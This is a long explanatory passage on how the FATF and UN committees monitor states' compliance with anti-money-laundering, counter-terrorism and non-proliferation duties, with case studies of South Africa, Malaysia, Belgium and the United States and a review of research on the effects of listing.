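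The FATF can also press a state to go beyond what it agreed to in a treaty. Iran attached reservations when it joined the 1999 convention on terrorist financing, which is a normal way for a government to limit its consent. The FATF considers them too broad. It kept Iran on its blacklist in October 2026 partly for that reason, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA.

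### From the 2000 blacklist to today's lists

In February 2000 the FATF published twenty-five criteria for identifying uncooperative countries and territories. That June it named fifteen, including the Bahamas, Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. None was an FATF member. Four of the fifteen reformed enough to leave the list within a year, and the FATF added eight other countries in 2001. It removed the last country, Myanmar, in October 2006.

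Many governments resented this, reasonably, because a club was publicly condemning outsiders under criteria they had no part in writing. In 2009 the G20 group of large economies asked the FATF to revive its work on uncooperative jurisdictions, and the present system began in February 2010. It usually works like this:

1. Foreign experts evaluate the country. A bad enough report, or a refusal to take part, sends the case to a FATF review group.
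2. The country normally gets a year to fix its worst problems.
3. If it has not done enough, the FATF puts it on the grey list, and its government commits to an action plan with deadlines.
4. The country reports its progress to the FATF, whose members can update the lists at plenary meetings every February, June and October.
5. Once the country has completed the plan, a team visits to check that the reforms are working and likely to last. The members can then remove it from the list.
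6. A country that makes too little progress can move to the blacklist, officially the list of "High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action".

The FATF calls on its members to apply stricter checks to customers and transactions linked to any country on the blacklist. It also asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. For example, banks are supposed to end their correspondent relationships with North Korean banks. Myanmar, the only other country on the list, is subject only to the stricter checks.

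FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (February 2026) shows 22 jurisdictions on the grey list. In June, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined the list, and Algeria and Namibia left. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left in October, reducing the total to 18. Vietnam has until the next plenary to show real improvement before the FATF considers further steps.

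None of those eighteen has its own seat in the FATF, though Kuwait belongs to the Gulf Cooperation Council, which has one. That pattern has an innocent explanation, since members are mostly richer countries with stronger institutions. Members are also sometimes listed, as Türkiye was from 2021 to 2024. But politics matters too. Russia was on the 2000 blacklist, joined the FATF in 2003 and held its presidency ten years later. The other members suspended Russia in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but they have never agreed to Ukraine's repeated requests to put Russia on a list.

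### Why banks react

The FATF asks fairly little of banks when it puts a country on the grey list. It encourages its members to consider the listing when they assess risk, but does not call for stricter checks and warns against cutting off whole classes of customers. The American financial crime regulator was similarly mild after the October 2026 changes, telling banks to consider the FATF's position when they review their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

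Some governments have gone further than the FATF. From January 2024, British law required stricter checks on customers from countries on either list. Since 30 June 2026, the requirement has been automatic only for countries on the blacklist (HM Treasury, *Money Laundering Advisory Notice*, 2026). The notice tells businesses to consult the FATF's own list, so a plenary decision changes their legal duties without a vote in Parliament. This incorporation by reference in national law gives the FATF's decisions more direct force than any UN resolution has.

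Banks also have commercial reasons to be careful. A bank in Nairobi that wants to send dollars abroad generally needs a correspondent account, which is an account with a large international bank. The large bank may earn modest fees from the account but risks an enormous penalty if criminals use it. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion to settle American charges over drug money and breaches of sanctions. A country's grey-listing is a public warning that a prosecutor can quote later, so the large bank may ask more questions, charge more or close the account. Local banks and exporters then have a reason to press their government for reform.

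### South Africa, 2021 to 2025

South Africa had belonged to the FATF for eighteen years when evaluators published a report on the country in October 2021. They found serious gaps in its compliance with half of the forty recommendations and reported that years of high-level corruption had weakened the police and prosecutors. The country had until October 2022 to improve.

By the end of December 2022 the government had enacted two laws that closed many of the gaps. One amended several statutes, including the rules on who really owns a company, and the other updated the law on terrorism. The FATF still listed the country on 24 February 2023 because too little had changed in practice. Many of the 22 items in the action plan concerned results, such as more investigations of complex money laundering, more requests to other countries for evidence and quicker access to information about companies'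 owners.

South Africa had finished 20 of the 22 items by February 2025 and the rest by June. The last two required a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions. A team visited in July, and the FATF removed South Africa on 24 October 2025, along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria (Digital Policy Alert, *FATF released updated list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2025).

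The threat of listing seems to have produced the laws, since parliament passed them before the listing took effect. The listing itself pressured investigators and prosecutors. A study that counts only the laws a country passes after it is listed would miss the threat's effect.

The economic cost is harder to judge. The National Treasury predicted limited damage, partly because none of the 22 items concerned the checks that banks carry out. The EU added South Africa to its own list of high-risk countries later in 2023, which meant extra checks on transactions with Europe. But the country also had its worst power cuts on record that year, and investors had many other reasons to hesitate.

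### Evidence on laws and on money

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), by the political scientist Julia Morse, is the best-known work on listing and legislation. It compares how quickly listed countries and others made terrorist financing a crime in line with the FATF's standard after the new lists began in 2010. Listed countries acted sooner, and market pressure appeared to be an important reason. The paper also traces the process in Thailand, which moved from the grey list to the blacklist in February 2012, passed new laws a year later and left the lists in June 2013.

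This is good evidence that listing speeds up legislation, but it is less clear how much of the effect comes from banks. A listed government also gets, at the same time, a written plan, a deadline, regular questions from officials of powerful countries and often technical help. Any of these could speed up a bill.

Estimates of the effect on flows of money vary much more. An IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which economic and political factors to control for. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. They also estimated falls of 3.0 per cent of GDP in foreign direct investment, 2.9 per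 cent in portfolio investment and 3.6 per cent in other flows, such as bank loans.

For an economy the size of South Africa's, 7.6 per cent of GDP would be nearly $30 billion a year. That seems too high to use as a forecast for a large country with deep financial markets. The figure is an average across very different economies, and the method can only adjust for differences that appear in the data. If investors were already leaving because they knew of a coming crisis or scandal, the estimate would wrongly count their withdrawals as an effect of the listing.

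Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016). They used records from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages, to compare payments before and after countries were put on the grey list. The number of payments from abroad fell by up to 10 per cent, while the number going out did not change. They found little sign of an effect on trade. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017), by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, studied 126 countries from 1996 to 2014 and found no general tendency for capital to leave blacklisted countries.

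These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measure different things. A 10% drop in the number of payments could accompany a large fall in investment if the missing payments were large. Offshore centres may also attract some customers because their rules are weak, which would mask the loss of more cautious customers. Still, the estimates range from no effect to several per cent of GDP, so the IMF paper's figure is not a settled estimate of the cost of a listing. Governments may act on the cost they fear, whatever the actual cost, as South Africa's parliament apparently did.

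### Evidence on crime

Countries often pass the required laws without enforcing them effectively. Billingslea told the Security Council in March 2019 that about half of the countries the FATF had assessed had the laws needed for targeted financial sanctions against terrorists, but fewer than one in five were applying the sanctions effectively (FATF, 2019).

It is harder still to show that the standards have reduced money laundering, because nobody knows how much laundering there is. In 1998 Michel Camdessus, then head of the IMF, put it at 2 to 5 per cent of world GDP and called that "a consensus range". The UN's drugs and crime office estimated 2.7 per cent for 2009. That falls within Camdessus's range, so the two estimates are compatible with a rise, a fall or no change.

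The same UN study estimated that governments seized or froze well under 1 per cent of the laundered money. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, calculated that the whole system takes about 0.1 per cent of criminals' income and that businesses spend far more on compliance than governments recover. The figures behind these calculations are rough, and they leave out crimes deterred because moving the money looked too risky, as well as the help that bank records gave investigators in other cases. Those benefits may be large, but after more than thirty years nobody has measured them well.

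## Checking compliance: self-reports, expert visits and mutual evaluation

Nobody can directly measure hidden crimes such as money laundering, so monitors mostly examine governments. They can ask a government to describe its own laws, send experts to visit, or have experts from other states grade it against a common standard.

| Method | Where the evidence comes from | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
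|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The government | Missing laws; states that do not answer | Laws that nobody enforces |
| Expert visit | Officials and sites in the host country | Weak agencies, poor border checks, training needs | Whatever the host keeps out of sight |
| Mutual evaluation | Laws, statistics, case histories, interviews with officials and firms | A gap between a country's laws and its results | How firms behave when no assessor is there |

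The Kimberley Process combines annual self-reports with review visits.

### What a state's own report can show

The International Peace Institute's *Guide to UN Counterterrorism* (2012) describes reporting to the Counter-Terrorism Committee as an obligation, although resolution 1373 only "calls upon" states to report. The distinction made little difference at first, since all 191 UN members had sent at least one report by mid-2003.

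The committee's experts compared each report with the resolution and sent the government a confidential letter with questions, and the answers usually led to another letter. Greenstock, the first chairman, insisted that the committee was not a tribunal. In November 2001 the Council told the committee to look for ways to help states, for example with model laws. A government that admitted a gap could therefore expect advice rather than blame, which gave it a good reason to be candid. But it lost little by being vague, and reports often arrived late as officials tired of the questions.

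An expert in New York can learn from a country's self-report whether it has a law against financing terrorism, but not whether the police have ever used that law.

The 1540 Committee turns states' reports into a grid, which it calls a matrix. Its experts complete one for each state, using the state's reports and other official information, with a field for each element of the resolution. According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, a field can contain one of four marks:

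- an X if the state has taken a relevant step or cited a legal basis for one;
- a question mark if the laws cited may be incomplete or beside the point;
- "NA" if the state has specified in a binding instrument that it has none of the materials or facilities concerned;
- a blank if there is too little information for an X or a question mark.

An X does not mean that the state has met its duty, since a country with an export-licensing law could get one even if no company had ever applied for a licence. A blank may mean that the state has no law or that it has not told anyone about it. The committee sends each updated grid to the government for comment and publishes it only with the government's consent. It says that the grids are "not a tool for measuring compliance" and uses them mainly to find out who needs help, a purpose they serve well.

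### Expert visits by the Counter-Terrorism Committee

In 2004 the Council gave the Counter-Terrorism Committee a permanent expert staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED). CTED assesses countries by reviewing documents and visiting them. Specialists from other organizations often join the visits. For example, a two-day follow-up visit to Norway in June 2025 included experts from the UN's shipping and drugs-and-crime agencies, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Counter-Terrorism Committee conducts follow-up assessment visit to Norway* (2025).

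The committee chooses each year which countries to visit, but CTED must then ask each government for its consent. The present procedure, as the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee sets it out, continues as follows:

1. The team meets officials, travels to relevant sites and presents its main findings before it leaves. It sends the committee a preliminary assessment within two weeks.
2. The government receives a full draft report within 45 days and has 30 days to respond.
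3. CTED considers the response and sends the report to the committee, whose members may amend it before they adopt it.
4. The government says which passages it wants to keep confidential.
5. Within nine months it reports on what it has done about the recommendations. The committee may also ask for an oral briefing within fifteen months.

A visit can uncover what a written report would leave out, such as a border post with no access to a database of stolen passports. But a government with something to hide can refuse the visit. The committee's fifteen members can also amend the experts' draft, which is a weakness because those members are governments with their own allies and rivals.

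The findings are also generally unavailable to banks, journalists and voters. An earlier version of the procedures, the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Procedures for CTC Visits to Member States*, kept the whole report confidential unless the visited state decided otherwise. CTED now shares reports with other UN counter-terrorism bodies through a password-protected platform, except where the state objects. The earlier procedure also called for a reply within 90 days, which is less time than states have now.

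Confidentiality helps because officials may show visitors a weakness that they would deny in public. But it also means that a government faces almost no consequences for ignoring the advice.

### A FATF evaluation, step by step

The FATF publishes its grades. The IMF, the World Bank and the FATF's regional bodies grade countries by the same method, so a report on Latvia is broadly comparable with one on Singapore.

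1. **Assessors.** The FATF or one of the other bodies assembles a team, mostly officials from several other governments. It normally includes lawyers, financial supervisors and people with experience of investigations.
2. **Desk review.** The country sends its laws and regulations, and the assessors compare them with the forty recommendations. It also sends statistics and examples of cases.
3. **On-site visit.** The team interviews ministries, police, prosecutors, supervisors, banks and other businesses. The visits to Belgium in 2025 and the United States in 2026 each took about three weeks.
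4. **Ratings.** The assessors draft forty ratings for the country's laws and eleven for its results. The government can comment on the drafts and argue for better grades.
5. **Plenary debate.** Delegates discuss the most contested points and can change ratings before they adopt the report.
6. **Publication.** Reviewers from the wider network check the report for quality and consistency. The plenary adopted the reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026, for example, and planned to publish them in April and May, according to FATF (2026).
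7. **Follow-up.** The country reports back on its progress, more often if its grades were poor. In the current round it also receives a list of priority reforms to finish within three years. Very poor grades can lead to the grey list.

The ratings for laws are called "technical compliance". A country is compliant with a recommendation if the assessors find no shortcomings, largely compliant if they find minor ones, partially compliant if they find moderate ones and non-compliant if they find major ones. The FATF treats the top two grades as satisfactory.

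The ratings for results are called "effectiveness" ratings. They cover eleven goals, such as investigating and punishing money laundering, and each goal is rated high, substantial, moderate or low. According to FATF (2022), "moderate" means that the country has achieved the goal only to some extent and needs major improvements.

### Malaysia's full marks for law

In December 2025, Malaysia's laws received a satisfactory rating on all forty FATF recommendations, with 24 rated "compliant" and 16 "largely compliant". Of its eleven ratings for results, six were substantial, five were moderate and none was high. Comparing the ratings for laws and results on each subject in FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) shows where the problems are.

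| Subject | Laws | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating and punishing money laundering | Offence, duties and powers of investigators: all compliant | Moderate |
| Recovering criminal assets | Largely compliant | Moderate |
| Knowing who owns companies and trusts | Largely compliant; compliant | Moderate |
| Legal help to and from other countries | Largely compliant throughout | Moderate |
| Punishing terrorist financing | Offence: compliant | Substantial |

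Malaysian investigators have the powers they need, but too few of their cases reach court. One reason is that investigating the theft of billions of dollars from 1MDB, a state investment fund, by officials and their associates left the agencies with less capacity for other cases. The assessors thought the investigation showed that Malaysia could handle a complicated case. Malaysia recovered an impressive total of about €8 billion in the years under review, mostly from that case.

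Malaysia had no convictions for terrorist financing at the time of its 2015 evaluation. It has convicted seven people since 2019, and the assessors gave it the better rating, although they doubted that the sentences were tough enough. A self-report listing Malaysia's statutes would have made terrorist financing and money laundering look equally well covered.

Belgium did worse on results, with satisfactory ratings on 33 of the forty recommendations but only moderate ratings on nine of the eleven outcomes. FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) attributes this to a persistent lack of staff and money. Belgian authorities chose money-laundering cases partly by how profitable they would be, so they favoured cases with easily reached assets over complex ones. Supervisors also carried out few inspections outside the financial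 sector, although those inspections often found violations. The FATF said diamond dealers in particular needed closer supervision.

### The gap across 120 countries

The FATF's 2022 review of 120 evaluations found a similar pattern almost everywhere. The average country had satisfactory laws on 76 per cent of the forty recommendations but satisfactory results on only 21 per cent of the eleven outcomes.

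| | Satisfactory ratings for laws | Satisfactory ratings for results |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Other countries | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

The first figure, 76 per cent, is an average of ratings, according to the note to the review's chart, so a country can contribute to it while failing several recommendations. The review's summary describes it as the share of countries that have satisfactorily implemented the forty recommendations. The comparison also exaggerates the gap between laws and results a little, because the figures for laws include upgrades that countries received after their evaluations, while the figures for results come from the original reports. Some countries had probably improved their results too by 2022, but the 55-point gap is far too large for this to explain most of it.

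Company ownership was among the subjects on which countries did worst. About half of the countries had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent had satisfactory results. This matters because a criminal who controls a company under someone else's name can open accounts and buy property without appearing in any record.

### Global Shell Games

The FATF's standards require firms that set up companies for customers to identify the real owner. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to test whether the firms do so, which let them check compliance without relying on governments.

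In *Global Shell Games* (2014), a guest post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, Jason Sharman explained that the team used 21 fictitious identities to ask for a company whose owner nobody could trace. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Some of the supposed customers came from small, rich countries with little corruption. Others came from very corrupt countries and worked in government procurement, or had profiles that should have suggested terrorist financing. The researchers varied the emails at random so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. Some mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and others offered extra money for secrecy.

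Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent did not ask for any identity document. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties, and offering extra money made them less careful.

The differences between countries were more surprising. The team calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about eight firms in rich countries, twelve in developing countries and twenty-five in tax havens before one offered an untraceable company. An anonymous company was therefore likely to be harder to buy on a small Caribbean island than in the United States or Britain.

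A likely reason is that the FATF and rich governments had been threatening tax havens since 2000, and the havens had responded by licensing and inspecting these firms. In the United States, most firms that formed companies had no legal duty at the time to ask who owned those companies. The countries with the most influence over the standard applied it less strictly at home than many of the countries they had pressed to adopt it.

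*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) covered 1,639 firms in 176 countries and again found that firms in the rich countries of the OECD complied less than those in developing countries. This does not independently confirm the earlier finding, because the same researchers were involved. They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, and Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) compared the two rounds with a database of changes in countries' rules.

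The experiment is limited because the researchers did not form the companies. A firm that asked for nothing by email might have required a passport before forming the company, and a firm that did ask might have accepted a forgery. But the FATF's own assessors found similar weaknesses. In a sample of 59 evaluations, they judged that company service providers were reporting suspicious transactions in line with their country's risks in only 6 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for banks.

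FATF assessors visit on dates the government has known for months and speak to firms that expect them. Undercover emails are cheap by comparison, but unfortunately official evaluations don't include them.

### Do peers go easy on one another?

Delegates who decide another country's grades know that their own country will be graded too. A government can lobby them before the plenary, promise support in return or threaten to be difficult later. It's hard to say how much bargaining goes on, because the drafts and the debate are confidential and outsiders can't compare the grades assessors proposed with the ones delegates adopted. Critics can fairly object to the secrecy itself.

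FATF members get much better grades for results than other countries, but they also tend to be richer, with more prosecutors and better records, which could explain the difference without any favouritism. The grades for company ownership are harder to explain this way. The FATF's review gave satisfactory grades for results to 16 per cent of members and 7 per cent of other countries, whereas the undercover researchers found that firms in rich countries were the laxest. The two measure different things, since assessors also consider whether the police can find out who owns a company by other means. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to treat the grades as neutral measurements.

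Evidence also suggests that powerful members cannot bargain away every bad grade. The United States received the lowest possible rating for results on company ownership in FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016), and received it again in 2026. Belgium, a founding-era member, received nine moderate ratings. Bargaining probably improves grades slightly, and a country that just misses a threshold has the most to gain from it.

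### Learning to pass the test

The evidence that states prepare for evaluations is stronger. The FATF expects every country to study its risks and then design its policies around them. In the sample of 59 evaluations, nearly two-thirds of countries had finished such a study in the year before the assessors came, which left little time to act on it. For more than half, it was their first. The FATF itself complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

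The current round, which began with Latvia in June 2025, is meant to make this harder through more frequent evaluations that place more weight on results. But governments can prepare for a test of results too. Malaysia must now show a sustained increase in money-laundering prosecutions and convictions, and a country in that position could meet such a target by bringing many small cases and leaving the powerful alone. Assessors can object, and often do, that the cases don't match the country's main risks, but that is a matter of judgement, so governments can lobby against it more easily than against a finding that a law is missing.

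The American report shows why the change was still worthwhile. The FATF published it on 1 December 2026 and gave the United States satisfactory ratings on 30 of the 40 recommendations and nine of the 11 outcomes (Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*). Malaysia has better laws on paper but weaker results by the FATF's own measure, so a system that graded only laws would have ranked it above the United States.

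### Does public grading change laws?

Even if most of these criticisms are right, bad grades may still lead to better laws. In the previous round, just over half of the assessed countries initially received a satisfactory rating for their rules on assessing risk, and the share rose to 75 per cent in follow-up reports. This is better evidence than a comparison between rounds, because the FATF rewrote its recommendations between them. But it is not conclusive, because nearly every country is evaluated, which leaves no ungraded group for comparison. Some of the pressure also comes from the threat of the grey list, which Julia Morse found speeds up legislation.

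Nobody seriously expects the FATF to put the United States on that list, so the American case tests whether a bad rating can matter without that threat. In 2016 the FATF rated American rules on company ownership non-compliant. Congress then passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, and reporting began in January 2024. That year the FATF raised the rating two grades, to largely compliant (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). Campaigners had wanted such a law for years, so the bad rating was at most one cause, but it gave them a useful argument.

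In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the reform, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. Pycraft reports that the department had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies and now plans to delete the information about Americans. The original rule would have covered some 32 million companies, but the new one covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year. The 2026 evaluation lowered the law's rating to partially compliant and called on the United States to remove the exemption for Americans.

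The FATF has placed the United States in its more intensive follow-up process, which requires more reporting and sets a list of reforms to finish within three years. A smaller country with the same gap might worry about losing its correspondent banks, but the United States does not need to, because banks everywhere depend on access to dollars.

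## When universal duties exceed what a state can carry out

The United States could have kept collecting reports on who owns American companies, but it chose not to. Other governments fail to meet international duties because they lack staff or money, or because their few officials are busy with more important domestic work.

| Reason | What the record would probably show | What might change it |
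|---|---|---|
| Will not | Capable agencies; public objections; refused visits | Pressure, or a better bargain |
| Cannot | Gaps under many agreements at once; requests for help; laws that produce no inspections or court cases | Money, training, simpler duties |
| Has more urgent needs | Competent work on other subjects; gaps where the local danger is small | Help that also meets a local need, or a narrower duty |

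In practice the three are hard to tell apart. Brazil passed its law on freezing terrorists' assets late and under FATF pressure, which suggests that it had always been able to act. But in the 1540 Committee's grids, a blank looks the same whatever the reason. According to the Arms Control Association, almost all states reported far fewer laws than they had, so the committee began to look for unreported laws in public sources such as official gazettes.

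### What the 1540 reviews found

By the 2022 comprehensive review, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the 1540 Committee at least one report, up from 176 in 2016. The committee contacted the other eight in June 2024, met several of them, and wrote again in September 2025. The count was still 185 in March 2026, according to Security Council Report.

*UNSCR 1540 Compass* (2024), a journal from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, gives the review's figures on actual measures. Each state's grid has 228 fields, for a total of 44,004. The committee found at least one relevant measure in 24,841 of them, or 56 per cent, about six percentage points more than in 2016.

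| Part of the grid | Fields with at least one measure |
|---|---|
| No state support for non-state actors (paragraph 1) | 79% |
| Laws against private weapons activity (paragraph 2) | 77% |
| Border and export controls (paragraph 3) | 51% |
| Accounting for materials and protecting them (paragraph 3) | 40% |
| Nuclear weapons | 61% |
| Chemical weapons | 58% |
| Biological weapons | 50% |
| Western European and other states | 86% |
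| Eastern Europe | 85% |
| Asia-Pacific | 53% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 47% |
| Africa | 38% |

States score highest on the easiest duty. Paragraph 1 requires them to refrain from something, and 153 governments, or 79 per cent of the membership, have stated that they will. Scores are lower for duties that require inspectors and equipment.

The average African state has a measure in about 87 of 228 fields, compared with about 196 for the average Western state. African states gained around eight points between the 2016 and 2022 reviews. At that pace, they would need more than thirty years to reach the current Western level.

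The review also found measures in 59 per cent of the fields on legal frameworks and 54 per cent of those on enforcement and penalties. The second figure includes penalties that exist only on paper, so comparing the two can understate the gap between law and practice. FATF assessors, who also check results, found a far larger gap.

These figures are based on grids that the committee had updated by 2021, and no later set exists. The committee asked governments for new information by the end of May 2026 so it could prepare the next review.

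### How far older treaties explain the pattern

Kiwako Tanaka, who served in the committee's Group of Experts from 2018 to 2023, argues in the UNICRI journal that most states rely on laws they passed to carry out treaties they had already joined. Scores are higher on subjects that a treaty covers.

States without nuclear weapons, for example, sign inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency that lead them to control the production, use and storage of nuclear materials. The agreements do not cover transport, and fewer states control it. The biological weapons convention has no explicit rules on securing dangerous germs, so states that rely on it usually lack such rules. No universal treaty covers export controls. Even in South-East Asia, a major trading region, only six of the eleven members of the regional bloc ASEAN had export-control laws by March 2026, according to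 *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

Other governments rely on their counter-terrorism laws. These may define non-state actors only as terrorists or organized criminals, which leaves out a dealer who just wants money.

Tanaka concludes that many states seem to have made no special effort beyond their treaties. If so, the Council's order added much less in practice than its legal force suggests. The grids do not fully prove this, because they do not record why a parliament acted. Some governments may have finally carried out an old treaty because of the resolution.

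### What predicts implementation

A doctoral dissertation, *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), used data on every UN member from 2006 to 2015 to test what might explain how much of the resolution each state carried out. Richer countries had carried out more, as had those that received more foreign aid and those with political will, security interests at stake, relevant industries or busy transit ports. States also tended to carry out more when their neighbours did.

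These results support both of the usual theories of compliance, that states fail to comply because they lack the means and that they fail because they see too little benefit. Surprisingly, after controlling for the other factors, members of the Non-Aligned Movement had implemented more than other states, although the movement had led the objections in 2004. Opposition to how the Council made the rule is evidently a poor guide to who will follow it.

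The correlation with aid does not show that aid works, since donors may prefer governments that already want to act. The dissertation also found that the states that matter most for proliferation had carried out more of their relevant duties than the average state, and concluded that the world is safer than in 2004. The data do not establish that conclusion, because they count laws and controls and do not measure danger.

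After fifty-two interviews and fieldwork, Shirazyan judges the system's performance weak in *Building a Universal Counter-Proliferation Regime*, even though states had reported more than 145 measures each on average. Part of the explanation is that the committee's early efforts to win acceptance limited its ability to manage what states did. It had promised not to judge any state, so it could hardly tell a government which of its gaps was dangerous.

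### What a small state would need

Take a small island state with a container port, a university laboratory and a few firms that import chemicals. It has no weapons programme and no nuclear material. The resolution's text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), does not itemize offices or staff, but to meet it in full the island would need roughly the following:

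- **A criminal law** that covers all three kinds of weapon and their means of delivery, including attempts, accomplices and financing, with police and prosecutors who can build a case under it.
- **A register of sensitive materials**, with a legal duty on laboratories, importers and warehouses to report what they hold. Inspecting a germ collection takes different training from inspecting a chemical store.
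- **Security rules for those sites**, and somebody to check the locks, guards and staff.
- **Border officers** who can recognize a suspicious cargo, with access to testing equipment and to intelligence from abroad. They also need powers over brokers, who may arrange a sale without touching the goods.
- **A licensing office** for exports, re-exports and goods passing through the port. It needs engineers or chemists who can say whether a particular pump or valve is sensitive, and a way to check who will finally use it.
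- **Financial supervisors** who can stop banks, insurers and shippers from serving an illegal deal.
- **A coordinator** to keep the ministries in step and answer the committee's letters.

One official can do several of these jobs, and neighbouring islands could share a laboratory or a chemist. The resolution requires only "appropriate" measures, so a simple permit system may be enough. Even so, the work involves many parts of government. Costa Rica, which is much larger than this island, brought more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions to a workshop in April 2026 just to write its action plan.

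### Laws that outrun the people who apply them

A state short of lawyers can use legal text drafted by others. VERTIC, a London organization that helps governments carry out treaties, has drafting toolkits, and in a Stimson Center pilot project focused on the Caribbean, volunteer lawyers and students prepared prototype laws. A parliament can pass such a law in a week, but customs officers to enforce it are harder to get from outside.

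Lebanon has also had trouble applying its laws, though not because it copied a model law. At the end of 2018, its prime minister merged two overlapping bodies into a national commission with members from 24 ministries, directorates and other institutions. Bilal Nsouli, who heads the commission, told the UNICRI journal that Lebanon may have commendable laws on some of these subjects but falls short in applying them. Customs staff needed training, and chemicals with both civilian and weapons uses had to be added to their control systems. The country also lacked a full inventory of such goods. Nsouli said traders mattered as much as factories because they may store imported stock for up to two years.

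Nsouli was asking for a donor-funded project, so he had a reason to stress the gaps. But Lebanon had already suffered from poor control of stored chemicals. In August 2020, about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which officials had left in a Beirut port warehouse for years, exploded and killed more than 200 people. Resolution 1540 addresses weapons rather than accidents like this one, but inspectors and an accurate inventory would help with both.

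### Matching requests with donors

Paragraph 7 of the resolution "invites" states to help if they can, but it creates no fund and obliges nobody to pay. Since 2008 the committee has passed governments' requests for help to possible donors, who respond if they are interested.

The system gets little use. In November 2025 the 1540 Committee listed 46 states and 20 organizations offering help, but it had received only five new requests that year. It received four in 2021 and none that needed matching in 2022, according to its March 2023 briefing.

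A likely explanation for this is that writing a good request takes expertise. A lack of need is a very unlikely one, because the 2022 review recorded that some governments lacked money, technical expertise, legal frameworks and the means of enforcement. Mara Zarka and Sarah Case Lackner, of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, suggest letting states consult experts while drafting requests and asking donors to describe their offers more precisely. A survey of the national officials who deal with the committee found that many had difficulty with reporting and were unsure of their role. Only 34 of the 105 officials contacted replied, and the least active offices were probably the least likely to answer.

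The committee revised its procedure in November 2024 to speed up the matching, and it approved its first technical guide in September 2025. The guide covers only export controls. The Council had first raised the idea of a guide to the whole resolution fourteen years earlier.

Much of the help bypasses the matching system, so the number of requests understates how much help states receive. In February 2026 India trained more than 20 officials from nine countries, including Kenya, Mongolia and Namibia. Germany paid for Costa Rica's workshop, and the Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* describes a public database that lists other projects. But participants at a meeting UNODA called in March 2026 on sharing costs between UN bodies described funding as increasingly constrained and competitive.

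These figures are counts of events and plans. They don't show whether trained officials stayed in their jobs or ever stopped a shipment, which a donor would most want to know.

### The grey list and the poorest countries

The FATF's standards are no easier for a poor state to carry out, and a state that fails to meet them can be put on the grey list. Seven of the 22 jurisdictions on the list in February 2026 were least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest and most vulnerable states: Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen. Least developed countries made up about a third of the list but less than a quarter of the UN's members. Only four of the 22 were high-income economies: Bulgaria, Kuwait, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands.

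In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to relieve this pressure. FATF (2024) explains that it will now give priority for review to countries with bad enough evaluations that are also one of the following:

- an FATF member;
- a high-income country, unless it has two or fewer banks;
- a country whose financial sector has assets above $10 billion.

A least developed country does not get priority unless FATF members agree that it poses a significant risk. If they do, the country can have two years instead of one to make progress before it may be listed. The FATF expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round of evaluations.

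The new criteria did not help countries still being judged under the old round. About a week after the announcement, the FATF added Angola to the grey list, along with Algeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Lebanon (Regulation Tomorrow, *FATF outcomes of plenary on 23-25 October 2024*, 2024). It is too early to test the forecast because the FATF published the first reports of the new round only in late 2025, and countries then get time to improve.

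The reform seems right in principle only if the FATF also presses harder on rich financial centres, because criminals can move far more money through a large centre with moderate weaknesses than through South Sudan. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, called for such pressure in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024).

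### Should every state have the same duty?

Supporters of universal duties argue that traffickers look for the country with the weakest controls. A. Q. Khan's network had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, which had no nuclear weapons programme and might have seemed a low priority. If the Council had exempted countries that looked harmless, smugglers would have known which countries to try.

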